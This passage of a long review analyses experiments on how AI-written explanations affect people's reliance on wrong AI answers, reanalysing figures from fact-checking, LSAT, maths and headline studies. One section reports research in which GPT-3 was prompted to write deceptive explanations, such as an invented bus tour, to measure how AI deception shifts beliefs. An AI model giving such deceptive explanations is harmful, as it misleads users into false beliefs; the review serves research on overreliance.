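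The researchers had expected uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. It fell by three points, which is well within what chance could produce. Some participants found these explanations confusing. For example, one explanation listed three reasons to doubt a verdict about tea bags while the screen still showed the model as 73 percent certain.

Explanations clearly affected what people read. Many participants apparently treated the explanation as a summary and skipped at least some of the evidence. But only three of the 208 never opened any evidence, and participants said they based their decision on it for 68 percent of the claims, more often than on anything else on the screen.

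### Why the two results differ

One possible reason is that the Copenhagen experiment was too small to detect the harm. The researchers recruited enough people for a 90 percent chance of finding a medium-sized effect. Given how much their participants varied, that is a gap of about 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. The published test implies a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of verdict explanations on the use of wrong verdicts, from a decrease of 5 points to an increase of 13.

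This rules out an effect as large as the 33 points in the Australian experiment, so the two results differ by more than chance. But it does not rule out the smaller effects that other researchers found when they added reasons to a verdict, which were about 5 points in the experiment by Kim and colleagues and 10 points in the Gemini experiment. If the true effect were 5 points, the Copenhagen experiment would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The paper fairly concludes that explanations do not necessarily lead to overreliance when people have the evidence, but its result does not show that explanations have no effect.

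The choices participants had also affected the results. Unsure participants in the Australian experiment still had to call the answer correct or incorrect, while those in the Copenhagen experiment could ask for more research without penalty. Copenhagen participants who had no explanation asked for more research on 27 percent of the right verdicts, whereas the Australian article readers rejected only about 9 percent of the right answers. The 36 percent and 60 percent figures for accepting mistakes are therefore not directly comparable.

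All the Copenhagen participants could choose more research, so that option alone cannot explain why the groups had similar results. But it could have hidden some of the harm from misleading explanations. One person might read the evidence and decide that the AI is wrong, while another who also reads a misleading explanation ends up unsure. Both would choose more research, even though the explanation weakened the second person's judgement. In a follow-up question, participants said whether they thought the AI was wrong or needed more information, but the main results combine these answers.

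The researchers first used a true-or-false question, but the three people who tried the task concentrated on the evidence and mostly ignored the AI. The team then reworded the question to draw attention to the AI's output and added a limit of five minutes per claim. Three people is a very small sample, but their behaviour suggests that readers with short, clear evidence and plenty of time may have little use for an explanation, good or bad.

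### Mistakes that were easy to see

The particular claims probably explain much of the result. The model gave only four wrong verdicts, and the evidence plainly contradicted most of them. The model judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but one excerpt contained the words "not all tea bags". It judged it false that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but a fact-check excerpt included the conclusion that this was "fair to say". Anyone who opened the right box could see the mistake without knowing the subject.

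Some of the explanations also included evidence that the verdict was wrong. The verdict explanation for Lagan Valley quoted the fact-checkers' finding that evidence backed the claim, then argued that the finding did not really apply. The model also rated as true a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament. Its explanation quoted a sentence saying that Ronaldo was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". Contradictions of this kind helped readers of ChatGPT's explanations catch its mistakes.

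The fourth wrong verdict concerned whether the economy is the top issue for college students. Both excerpts described polls in which it was, but the explanations treated the claim as false. The published materials list the model's prediction as true in one place and false in another. This may be only a misprint in the appendix, but if participants saw the same inconsistency, it would have given them another reason to choose more research.

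The Australian experiment had the opposite bias. Its researchers edited the wrong answers so that people could not recognize them by their style, and the explanation group had no article in which to find the contradiction. The model writing the explanations was also told to defend the answer, while the wrong explanations in Copenhagen came from a model that had misjudged the evidence. A model with those instructions would presumably have left out the sentence about the other captains.

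### Whether access to the evidence was the cause

The Copenhagen researchers think access to the evidence protected people from misleading explanations. Participants' comments offer some support. Several described comparing the AI's reasoning with the excerpts, and one wrote that by reading the explanations they "could spot errors in the AI's logic". People also used the AI's verdict less often on claims where they said they had relied on the evidence (50 percent) than on other claims (64 percent), according to the later version of the paper in Sun's thesis.

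Neither observation is conclusive. The 50 and 64 percent figures combine right and wrong verdicts, so a lower figure may mean that people were more suspicious, not that they were better at finding mistakes. People also chose when to rely on the evidence, and those who trusted the AI less did so more often. Most importantly, everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the researchers could not measure its effect. Sun acknowledges this in the thesis and adds that easy access to the evidence may have masked differences between the explanations.

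Access to the evidence does not always stop people from accepting a wrong verdict. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who had Wikipedia passages beside the explanation still accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts, but those passages were long. The Copenhagen excerpts were each about a paragraph long, and several included a professional fact-checker's conclusion. Evidence probably helps people reject wrong verdicts when they can quickly find the contradiction, which would also fit the results of the maze experiments.

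The evidence in the Copenhagen experiment was also trustworthy, or at least the researchers told participants to assume so. The researchers left out the sources' names to avoid bias, and many participants complained. Some looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen named none. A misleading excerpt full of figures might have persuaded these readers as easily as a misleading explanation.

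### Adding sources and explanations separately

Kim and colleagues came closest to separating the two influences, because they varied the explanation and the sources independently. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which answered half of them correctly. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

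| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. No other addition improved both figures by as much. Adding an explanation raised agreement in every case. With sources present, it raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 percent. This increase was slightly larger than the one without sources, though the difference could be due to chance, so the results don't show that access to sources makes explanations less harmful.

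The Copenhagen results are also consistent with an increase of about 9 points. The two experiments' results may therefore be closer than their conclusions suggest, and explanations may make people somewhat more willing to accept the model's mistakes even when the evidence is available.

The table also helps in interpreting the Australian result. Replacing the sources with an explanation, which resembles what the Australian researchers did, raised agreement with wrong answers by nearly 15 points. Removing the sources accounts for between 6 and 10 of those points, depending on which change is counted first, and adding the explanation accounts for the rest. If the Australian result splits similarly, a good part of its 33-point gap came from removing the article. To test this, the researchers would have needed a fourth group with neither the article nor an explanation.

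By the same calculation, explanations alone would help people more than sources alone if the model was right more than about 75 percent of the time. The threshold was almost the same for explanations and passages in the Australian experiment.

### Sources that most people never opened

The sources lowered overreliance even though participants clicked on at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could.

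When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had links but did not click and 19.5 percent for people without links. The web pages may not account for the whole gap between those who clicked and those who did not, because people who click may be more careful or may already have doubts, and they spent about twice as long on each question. The gap between people who ignored the links and people who had none is small enough to be chance.

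A likely reason the links in *Show me the evidence* made people trust wrong answers less is that some people found that the linked pages contradicted those answers. The researchers had obtained the links by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones. But the pages were real and mostly accurate, so a link under a wrong answer could lead to a page that refuted it. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its answer contradicted its sources. The paper suggests instead that the links may have worked mainly by looking credible, since so few people opened them. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because a credible-looking link should make people trust a wrong answer more.

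Sources also helped people tell good explanations from bad ones. Participants rated how well Theta justified each answer on a seven-point scale. Without sources, they rated explanations of wrong and right answers almost the same, at 5.51 and 5.52 on average. With sources, the averages were 5.44 and 5.99. But sources did not make people doubt their own mistakes. When Theta was wrong, participants' confidence in their answers averaged 4.92 out of seven if they saw only Theta's answer and 5.61 if they also saw an explanation and sources.

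Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT, and these people used sources far more often. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the error. In seven of the 11 cases where someone reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, the person had checked sources. However, the participants were talking through their reasoning on a video call with a researcher, which probably made them more diligent than they would have been alone.

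How much evidence people read seems to depend heavily on how easy it is to reach. Nearly everyone in the Copenhagen experiment opened some of the evidence, which was short and one click away in the same window. Most of Theta's users ignored links that led to full web pages. The tasks differed in other ways, so convenience may not be the whole reason. People clicked on Theta's links in 28 percent of cases without explanations and about 24 percent with them, though this difference could be chance. Together with the much larger drop in Copenhagen, it suggests that an explanation can discourage people from opening the evidence that would expose its mistakes. Kim and colleagues propose putting the sources above the explanation so that people come to them first, but did not test this.

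## Explanations of answers to test questions

In most experiments so far, explanations led people to accept more of the model's mistakes or made no clear difference. The strongest evidence that they can help people catch mistakes comes from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT questions along with ChatGPT-5's answers. Students who also read its explanations corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5 percent among those who saw only the answers.

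### Ten logic questions

Each question had four possible answers. The students were split into four groups of 20, and all of them saw which answer ChatGPT-5 had chosen. One group saw only that, another also read ChatGPT-5's explanations, a third read explanations written by people, and the last saw the probability ChatGPT-5 gave to each option. The researchers picked six questions that the model had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly, and did not alter its answers. Students earned 10 shekels, about three dollars, for each correct answer.

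To correct a wrong answer, a student had to choose the right one from the three remaining options, which is harder than rejecting the model's choice.

| What came with the model's answer | Agreed when the model was right | Corrected the model when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
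| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the model itself, which got 60 percent. They were 24 points more accurate than students who saw only its answers. About 16 of those points came from less underreliance, as students agreed with the model more often when it was right (0.6 × 26.7). The other 8 came from correcting more of its mistakes (0.4 × 20).

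The gain in accuracy is highly significant. The evidence on mistakes is weaker because it consists of only 38 corrections out of 80 with explanations and 22 out of 80 without. A rough test that treats these as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01. All the corrections also concern the same four questions, and four other mistakes might have been harder to spot. The advantage over human explanations, 38 corrections to 29, could be due to chance.

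Cohen and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI help. Students without ChatGPT-5 might have done better than those who saw only its answers, who got 48.5 percent of the questions right. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, who supplied the human explanations, people working alone got 67 percent of a set of LSAT questions right, but the two figures are not comparable because Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions.

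The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option, describing the option and how it related to the question, and showed students the text unedited. Unlike ordinary explanations, which support only one answer, these also covered the correct option when the model had chosen a wrong one, so a student who doubted the model's choice had information about the right answer.

The human explanations came partly from a test-preparation book. It explained only the correct answers, so a researcher working with Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for each incorrect answer. When the model was wrong, students shown the human explanations therefore read an argument designed to make its answer look right, which may be why they corrected fewer of its mistakes.

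### Premises on the page

When a model answers a logic question wrongly, a reader can find the error in the explanation itself, whereas checking a factual claim requires outside evidence. Suppose a passage states that every bus that stops at the harbour also stops at the station, and that the number 12 stops at the station. A model concludes that the 12 stops at the harbour, explaining that harbour buses stop at the station and the 12 does too. A careful reader can see that this does not follow, since other buses may also stop at the station. If the model had instead explained that the 12 has served the harbour since 2019, the reader would need a timetable to check the claim.

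*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, and that it does not matter much whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. Fok compares the ideal case to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. The highlighted maze paths that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested are also easier to check than to find.

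Checking an explanation can also be one-sided, because a bad argument for an answer does not prove the answer wrong. As Fok notes, a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. If the explanation of a multiple-choice question comments on every option, a reader who finds a bad argument for one option can then check the comments on the others.

But this theory would not have clearly predicted the LSAT result. Fok classifies the earlier LSAT explanations by Bansal and colleagues as not letting people verify the answer, even though the premises were on the page. If the theory is right, the wording of the explanation must matter as well as the type of question. The theory also risks being circular, because it is easy to decide that an explanation was checkable after learning that it helped.

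### Visual puzzles in the same paper

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on their other task, in which 100 students chose the missing piece of a grid of shapes from eight options. The AI was again right on six of ten puzzles. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.055).

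In one experiment, 27 master's students solved each puzzle alone, then saw an AI model's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most influenced the model's answer. The analysis covers 206 cases in which the student had first disagreed with the model. When the model was wrong, students were right 33.7 percent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 percent after the explanation. The explanations still made students more confident.

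Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, where the reader must translate words back into shapes. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. The puzzle experiments used older and weaker models, and the researchers asked Claude to explain only the option it thought best. In the 100-student experiment, they also chose the puzzles separately for each kind of help. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot isolate the cause.

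### Other experiments with LSAT questions

Larger LSAT experiments are less encouraging. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's answer did not raise people's overall accuracy and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This experiment had about 100 people per group and 20 questions, so it provides stronger evidence than the one with ChatGPT-5, but the explanations it tested were arguments that a person wrote to support one option.

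Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions. They avoided factual questions because people either know a fact or don't, whereas anyone can try to reason through a logic question. Participants answered alone, read GPT-4o's advice and explanation, and answered again. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose from 36.0 to 46.1 percent. It would have reached 62.1 percent if participants had always chosen the right answer when either they or GPT-4o had given it, so they achieved about two fifths of the possible gain.

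Every group in that experiment read at least some of the AI's reasoning, so the effect of the reasoning cannot be separated from the effect of the answer. The researchers varied the advice between groups. Highlighting uncertain words, or leaving readers to work out the recommended answer from hints, made people better at resisting wrong advice but also appeared to make them reject more correct advice. Only a plain reminder to verify the information significantly improved the balance between accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The reminder had no such effect when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

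The LSAT evidence shows only that short comments on every option, written by a capable model, helped well-paid students on one set of questions. It does not show that people can generally recognize a bad argument when they can read its premises.

### False trust on engineering exam problems

Readers must also be able to follow an explanation to check it, even when it contains all the information they need. One problem in the experiment with Indian engineering exam questions asked for the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *eˣ*) from −π/2 to π/2. The explanation pairs each *x* with −*x*. Since 1/(1 + *eˣ*) + 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) = 1, the denominator disappears, leaving the integral of *x*² cos *x* from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2. Someone who knows calculus can check this quickly, but the researchers had chosen participants who mostly could not.

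The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the model's answer. The second also saw its reasoning trace, the long text a model produces while working towards an answer, including false starts and corrections. The third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The fourth read an after-the-fact explanation, written by a model that was given the answer and had to explain why it was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation. Everyone judged four right and four wrong answers, and was paid three dollars for taking part plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

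The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts six answers and two of them are wrong, that person's false-trust rate is 33 percent. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, so if there were four wrong answers in all, the same person's overreliance is 50 percent.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
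|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.8% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. After-the-fact explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that both make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations gave participants useful information.

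Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between two groups would have to be roughly 14 points to be significant. The largest gap in the table is 11. The experiment therefore cannot rule out the increases of 5 to 10 points that other researchers measured when they added reasons to a wrong answer. People without the relevant knowledge accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they read, even when mistakes cost them money.

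Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also said whether they could solve each problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7 percent of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51 and 59 percent with one. On problems whose answer they said they knew immediately, the group without explanations judged 80 percent correctly, and no other group did better. These subgroups are small, but the results fit the idea that an explanation helps people little when they can already check the answer.

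Participants' views of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. They found 83 percent of after-the-fact explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a model had written them without using the original reasoning. They found only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces helpful. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they did not, those figures were 36 and 67 percent. Confusing traces seem to have made participants more cautious, and polished explanations remove that warning.

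### A score for explanations

Overreliance and false trust describe how people respond in one experiment. One group of researchers wanted to score the explanations themselves, so they defined error verifiability as the degree to which explanations help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. They had 19 university students judge mathematics answers with and without a model's reasoning.

To measure it, a rater first judges each answer without the explanation and then judges it again with the explanation. This sorts the answers into four kinds, and the score is the average of the shares judged correctly at the second attempt:

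*v* = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4

- *a* is the share of wrong answers first accepted that the rater now rejects.
- *b* is the share of wrong answers first rejected that the rater still rejects.
- *c* is the share of right answers first rejected that the rater now accepts.
- *d* is the share of right answers first accepted that the rater still accepts.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

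| Answers | First judgement | Number | Judged correctly with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |

The score is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.64. A rater who ignored the explanations and repeated every first judgement would score (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A rater who accepted everything would also score 0.5, despite being right about 80 of the 100 answers. A score above 0.5 therefore means the explanations moved the rater in the right direction on balance.

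Overall accuracy can rise even when explanations make a rater worse at catching wrong answers. In this example, the rater's accuracy rises from 70 to 81 percent, but the number of wrong answers caught falls from ten to eight. The explanations led the rater to accept more right answers, and this gain outweighed the extra wrong answers accepted. Looking at *a* and *b* separately makes overreliance easier to see.

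The raters in the main experiments were three small language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their ratings agreed moderately with those of the 19 students on 40 mathematics answers. The researchers did not compare models with people on factual questions, so the factual scores measure how models respond to explanations and may not apply to people.

### More accurate models, less visible mistakes

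More accurate models did not generally score better, and many scored worse. The table gives results for five of the seven models on a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Answers right | Score *v* | Wrong answers newly caught (*a*) | Wrong answers still rejected (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.76 | 47% | 72% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.79 | 51% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.63 | 7% | 50% |
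| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 7% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.65 | 16% | 36% |

When the raters had correctly rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's answers, the model's explanation changed their minds about three quarters of the time. This is some of the strongest evidence that a good model's wrong explanations can mislead, but the setup probably exaggerates the effect. The raters reasoned step by step before their first judgement but had to answer immediately after seeing the explanation. On the 40 answers that the students also judged, letting the raters reason after reading the explanation raised their accuracy from 85 to 91 percent.

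The best models also make very few mistakes on these problems. Those mistakes may be unusually subtle, and an error in the answer key would count as a mistake by the model. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick on harder mathematics, where it was right 90 percent of the time and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.83.

The researchers also report that training after the initial stage raises accuracy without consistently improving verifiability. But in their results, across two models and four sets of questions, the finished model always scored higher on verifiability than the model from the initial stage, by between 0.05 and 0.13. Most of that gain came when the models learned from example answers, and later training on people's preferences often added little.

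### Methods that raised the score

The researchers rewrote explanations in several ways while keeping the answers the same. Numbering the steps, using a more professional style and cutting repetition had no consistent effect. Adding expressions of doubt only where the model was least confident worked no better than adding them everywhere, because the models' confidence often did not reflect whether their answers were correct.

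Two methods worked, each on a different kind of question. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an answer with other attempts at the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems. Most of the improvement was on wrong answers. The smaller gains are less certain, because Tulu's unmodified arithmetic explanations scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 in different parts of the paper.

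On factual questions, reflect-and-rephrase did not reliably help, and in one case it lowered the score by 0.07. Repeated attempts can expose a faulty step in a calculation, but on a factual question they may all contain the same error or disagree without showing which answer is right. For these questions the researchers used oracle-rephrase, in which a model splits the explanation into separate statements and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each one. The rewritten explanation has a visible note beside any statement the checker judged wrong or could not verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on both sets of factual questions.

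Oracle-rephrase requires a checker that is more accurate than the model it checks. Someone with access to such a checker could ask it the question directly, and would then have to decide whether to trust its explanation.

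## Honest and deceptive explanations of the same headlines

In most of the experiments so far, the right and wrong explanations were about different claims, so a difference in people's responses could have come from the claims. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, avoided this by having a model write both an honest and a deceptive explanation for every headline. They report that the deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more. But most people already leaned towards the truth, so they had further to move when the AI argued for the false side. The explanations also added much less to the effect of a bare verdict than it appears at first sight from the paper's figures.

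### How GPT-3 argued both sides

The researchers used GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT that simply continues whatever text it receives. They gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and let it finish the sentence. They also included 12 sample explanations by PolitiFact journalists to show the style they wanted.

GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, 400 in all. The researchers ranked them automatically, favouring those that were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. They then checked the best ones for accuracy and logic, with instruction from a professional fact-checker, and dropped some at random to balance the set. This left 28 headlines with two explanations each.

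The results therefore describe carefully selected explanations rather than typical output. The researchers wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best, and they argue that a propagandist would also filter a model's output. They selected the honest explanations in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American organization that provides abortions and other health care, was planning an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 invented a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. In the honest one, it wrote that the organization had said nothing about such an event.

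The researchers gave GPT-3 no source material about the headlines, and even its honest explanations are sometimes inaccurate or poorly argued. One supports a true headline about Joe Biden's falling approval ratings in 2022 but calls him the vice president. Another offers only "Biden was in Poland in March" as support for the headline that Biden visited American troops there.

### What each person saw

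589 people rated headlines and 610 rated trivia, such as the false claim that Monaco is the smallest country in the world. Each person rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw the AI's feedback and could change their answer.

About half of the people in each group saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and the others saw the verdict followed by an explanation. Among those who rated headlines, 289 saw verdicts alone and 300 saw explanations. Everyone received about equal amounts of honest and deceptive feedback, and learned only at the end that some of it had been deceptive.

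Comparing the other participants with the group that saw only verdicts isolates the effect of the reasons. But an AI that is wrong half the time is no better than chance, and some participants may have noticed. People might be more likely to believe a more reliable AI when it is wrong.

### What the explanation added to the verdict

Danry and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients, which estimate how much each feature of the situation adds to the average rating. These coefficients are enough to calculate the average ratings people gave after the feedback. The last column gives discernment, the gap between the average ratings of true and false headlines.

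| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Most of the harm came from the verdict. Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. The deceptive explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases, about 6 percent of the scale's range. That was about a quarter of the total shift on false headlines and a fifth on true ones.

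That was still enough to reverse people's judgement on average. They believed true headlines slightly more than false ones after a deceptive verdict with no explanation, but believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

The paper does not test the quarter-point differences directly. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, which treats the groups of ratings as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.10 for false headlines and 0.14 for true ones. By that estimate, the effect is significant for false headlines but falls just short of significance for true ones. The combined half-point loss in discernment is clearer, at nearly three standard errors.

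When the feedback was honest, explanations raised discernment by 0.22 points. Whether they help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of honest feedback, this gain balances the 0.50-point loss from deceptive feedback when 0.22*a* = 0.50(1 − *a*), or at about 69 percent. Above that, people shown explanations would tell true headlines from false ones better than people shown bare verdicts, provided they kept responding as they did here. The 69 percent threshold is close to those in the Wikipedia and Gemini experiments, but those experiments compared explanations with source material, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

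### Why a coefficient of −0.72 is not a drop of 0.72 points

The paper's text reports that deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines beyond the effect of a deceptive verdict, and gives the figure −0.72. A reader would naturally take this to mean that belief fell by 0.72 points, which is nearly three times the actual difference.

The regression for headlines is:

belief = 1.68 + 1.94*T* − 0.07*E* + 0.71*D* + 0.22*ET* − 1.72*DT* + 0.32*DE* − 0.72*DET*

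Here *T* is 1 if the headline is true, *E* is 1 if the person saw an explanation, and *D* is 1 if the feedback was deceptive. Otherwise each is 0. For a false headline with honest feedback and no explanation, all three are 0, leaving the starting value of 1.68. For a true headline with a deceptive explanation, all three are 1 and the total is 2.36. Without the explanation, the terms containing *E* disappear and the total is 2.61, so the explanation lowers it by 0.25.

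The figure of −0.72 combines the effects of honest and deceptive explanations on true and false headlines. On true headlines, explanations changed belief by −0.25 when deceptive and +0.15 when honest, a difference of −0.40. On false headlines, they changed it by +0.25 when deceptive and −0.07 when honest, a difference of +0.32. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.72. This figure is a valid test of whether explanations strengthen the AI's influence in both directions, and it is highly significant, but more than a quarter of it comes from honest explanations that moved belief toward the truth.

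The same confusion affects the bare verdicts. The paper gives −1.72 as the effect of a deceptive verdict on true headlines, but the drop from 3.62 to 2.61 is only 1.01.

### Trivia

For trivia, deceptive explanations did not have a significant effect beyond that of the verdict.

| AI feedback | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 2.27 | 3.90 |
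| Deceptive verdict | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 3.47 | 2.25 |

The bare verdict had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines. People who saw only a deceptive verdict rated false trivia about one point more believable than true trivia. Adding an explanation changed the rating of false trivia by only 0.01 points and lowered the rating of true trivia by 0.18 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

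*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading. People also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 compared with 2.71 on a five-point scale), and someone with no opinion about the number of lifts in the Empire State Building has little reason to resist a verdict on it.

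The explanations may also be part of the reason. Many deceptive explanations for trivia only restate the verdict with an invented detail. For the true claim that the Empire State Building has more than 70 lifts, GPT-3 wrote that it has only 44, which gives the reader almost nothing beyond the word "false". The deceptive explanations of headlines more often supplied a supposed event, a source or a motive.

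### Whether deception persuades more than honesty

The claim in the paper's title is based on a separate analysis. Danry and colleagues measured how far each person's rating moved in either direction after reading an explanation. Ratings moved further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

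The paper also has a labeling error. In the text, the two figures are for true and false headlines, but the appendix table labels them as trivia and headlines. The text must be right, because the table's two columns contain 3,664 and 2,336 ratings, which add up to the 6,000 that 300 people produce by rating 20 headlines each. The proportions also fit the set of 17 true and 11 false headlines.

A bigger problem is that people did not start in the middle of the scale. Suppose someone rates a false headline 2, or "probably false". An honest explanation can lower the rating by one point at most, while a deceptive one can raise it by three. If both explanations move the rating 40 percent of the available distance, the honest one changes it by 0.4 points and the deceptive one by 1.2, so the deceptive one would look three times as persuasive.

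The paper does not report the average ratings before the feedback, but its other figures narrow them to small ranges. After honest explanations of false headlines, ratings averaged 1.61 and had moved by an average of 0.39, so the starting average was at most 2.00. After deceptive explanations, ratings averaged 2.64 and had moved by an average of 0.68, so the starting average was at least 1.96. By the same reasoning, the starting average for true headlines was between 3.23 and 3.30.

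| Headlines | Explanation | Starting average | Movement | Room to move | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | 2.0 | 0.39 | 1.0 | about 40% |
| False | Deceptive | 2.0 | 0.68 | 3.0 | about 23% |
| True | Honest | 3.3 | 0.54 | 1.7 | about 31% |
| True | Deceptive | 3.3 | 0.94 | 2.3 | about 41% |

After adjusting for how much room people had to change their beliefs, honest explanations changed beliefs about false headlines more than deceptive ones did. For true headlines, deceptive explanations still had the larger effect. Unequal room for change therefore explains only part of the result.

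People may also have less reason to change their rating when the AI agrees with them, even if the scale leaves them room. Someone who rated a true headline 4 and then read that it was true had already judged it correctly. The second slider started at the first rating, so keeping it took no effort. Honest feedback agreed with people more often than deceptive feedback did, because their first ratings leaned towards the truth for both true and false headlines.

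In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied how the wording of AI answers affects belief. On a 100-point scale, people moved about 25 points less towards the AI's position when they thought the AI agreed with them. The experiment did not compare honest with deceptive explanations, so deception cannot explain this effect.

Danry and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive explanations, like fake news, are more novel or more emotional. This could be true, but the experiment did not measure novelty or emotion. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive explanations only in cases where the AI contradicted the person and the person started equally far from the AI's position.

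Another solution is to start with claims people are unsure about. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants discussed theories they found partly credible, so their belief could either rise or fall. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their answer, a model could persuade them of a wrong answer about as easily as a right one.

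### Two other experiments with unequal room

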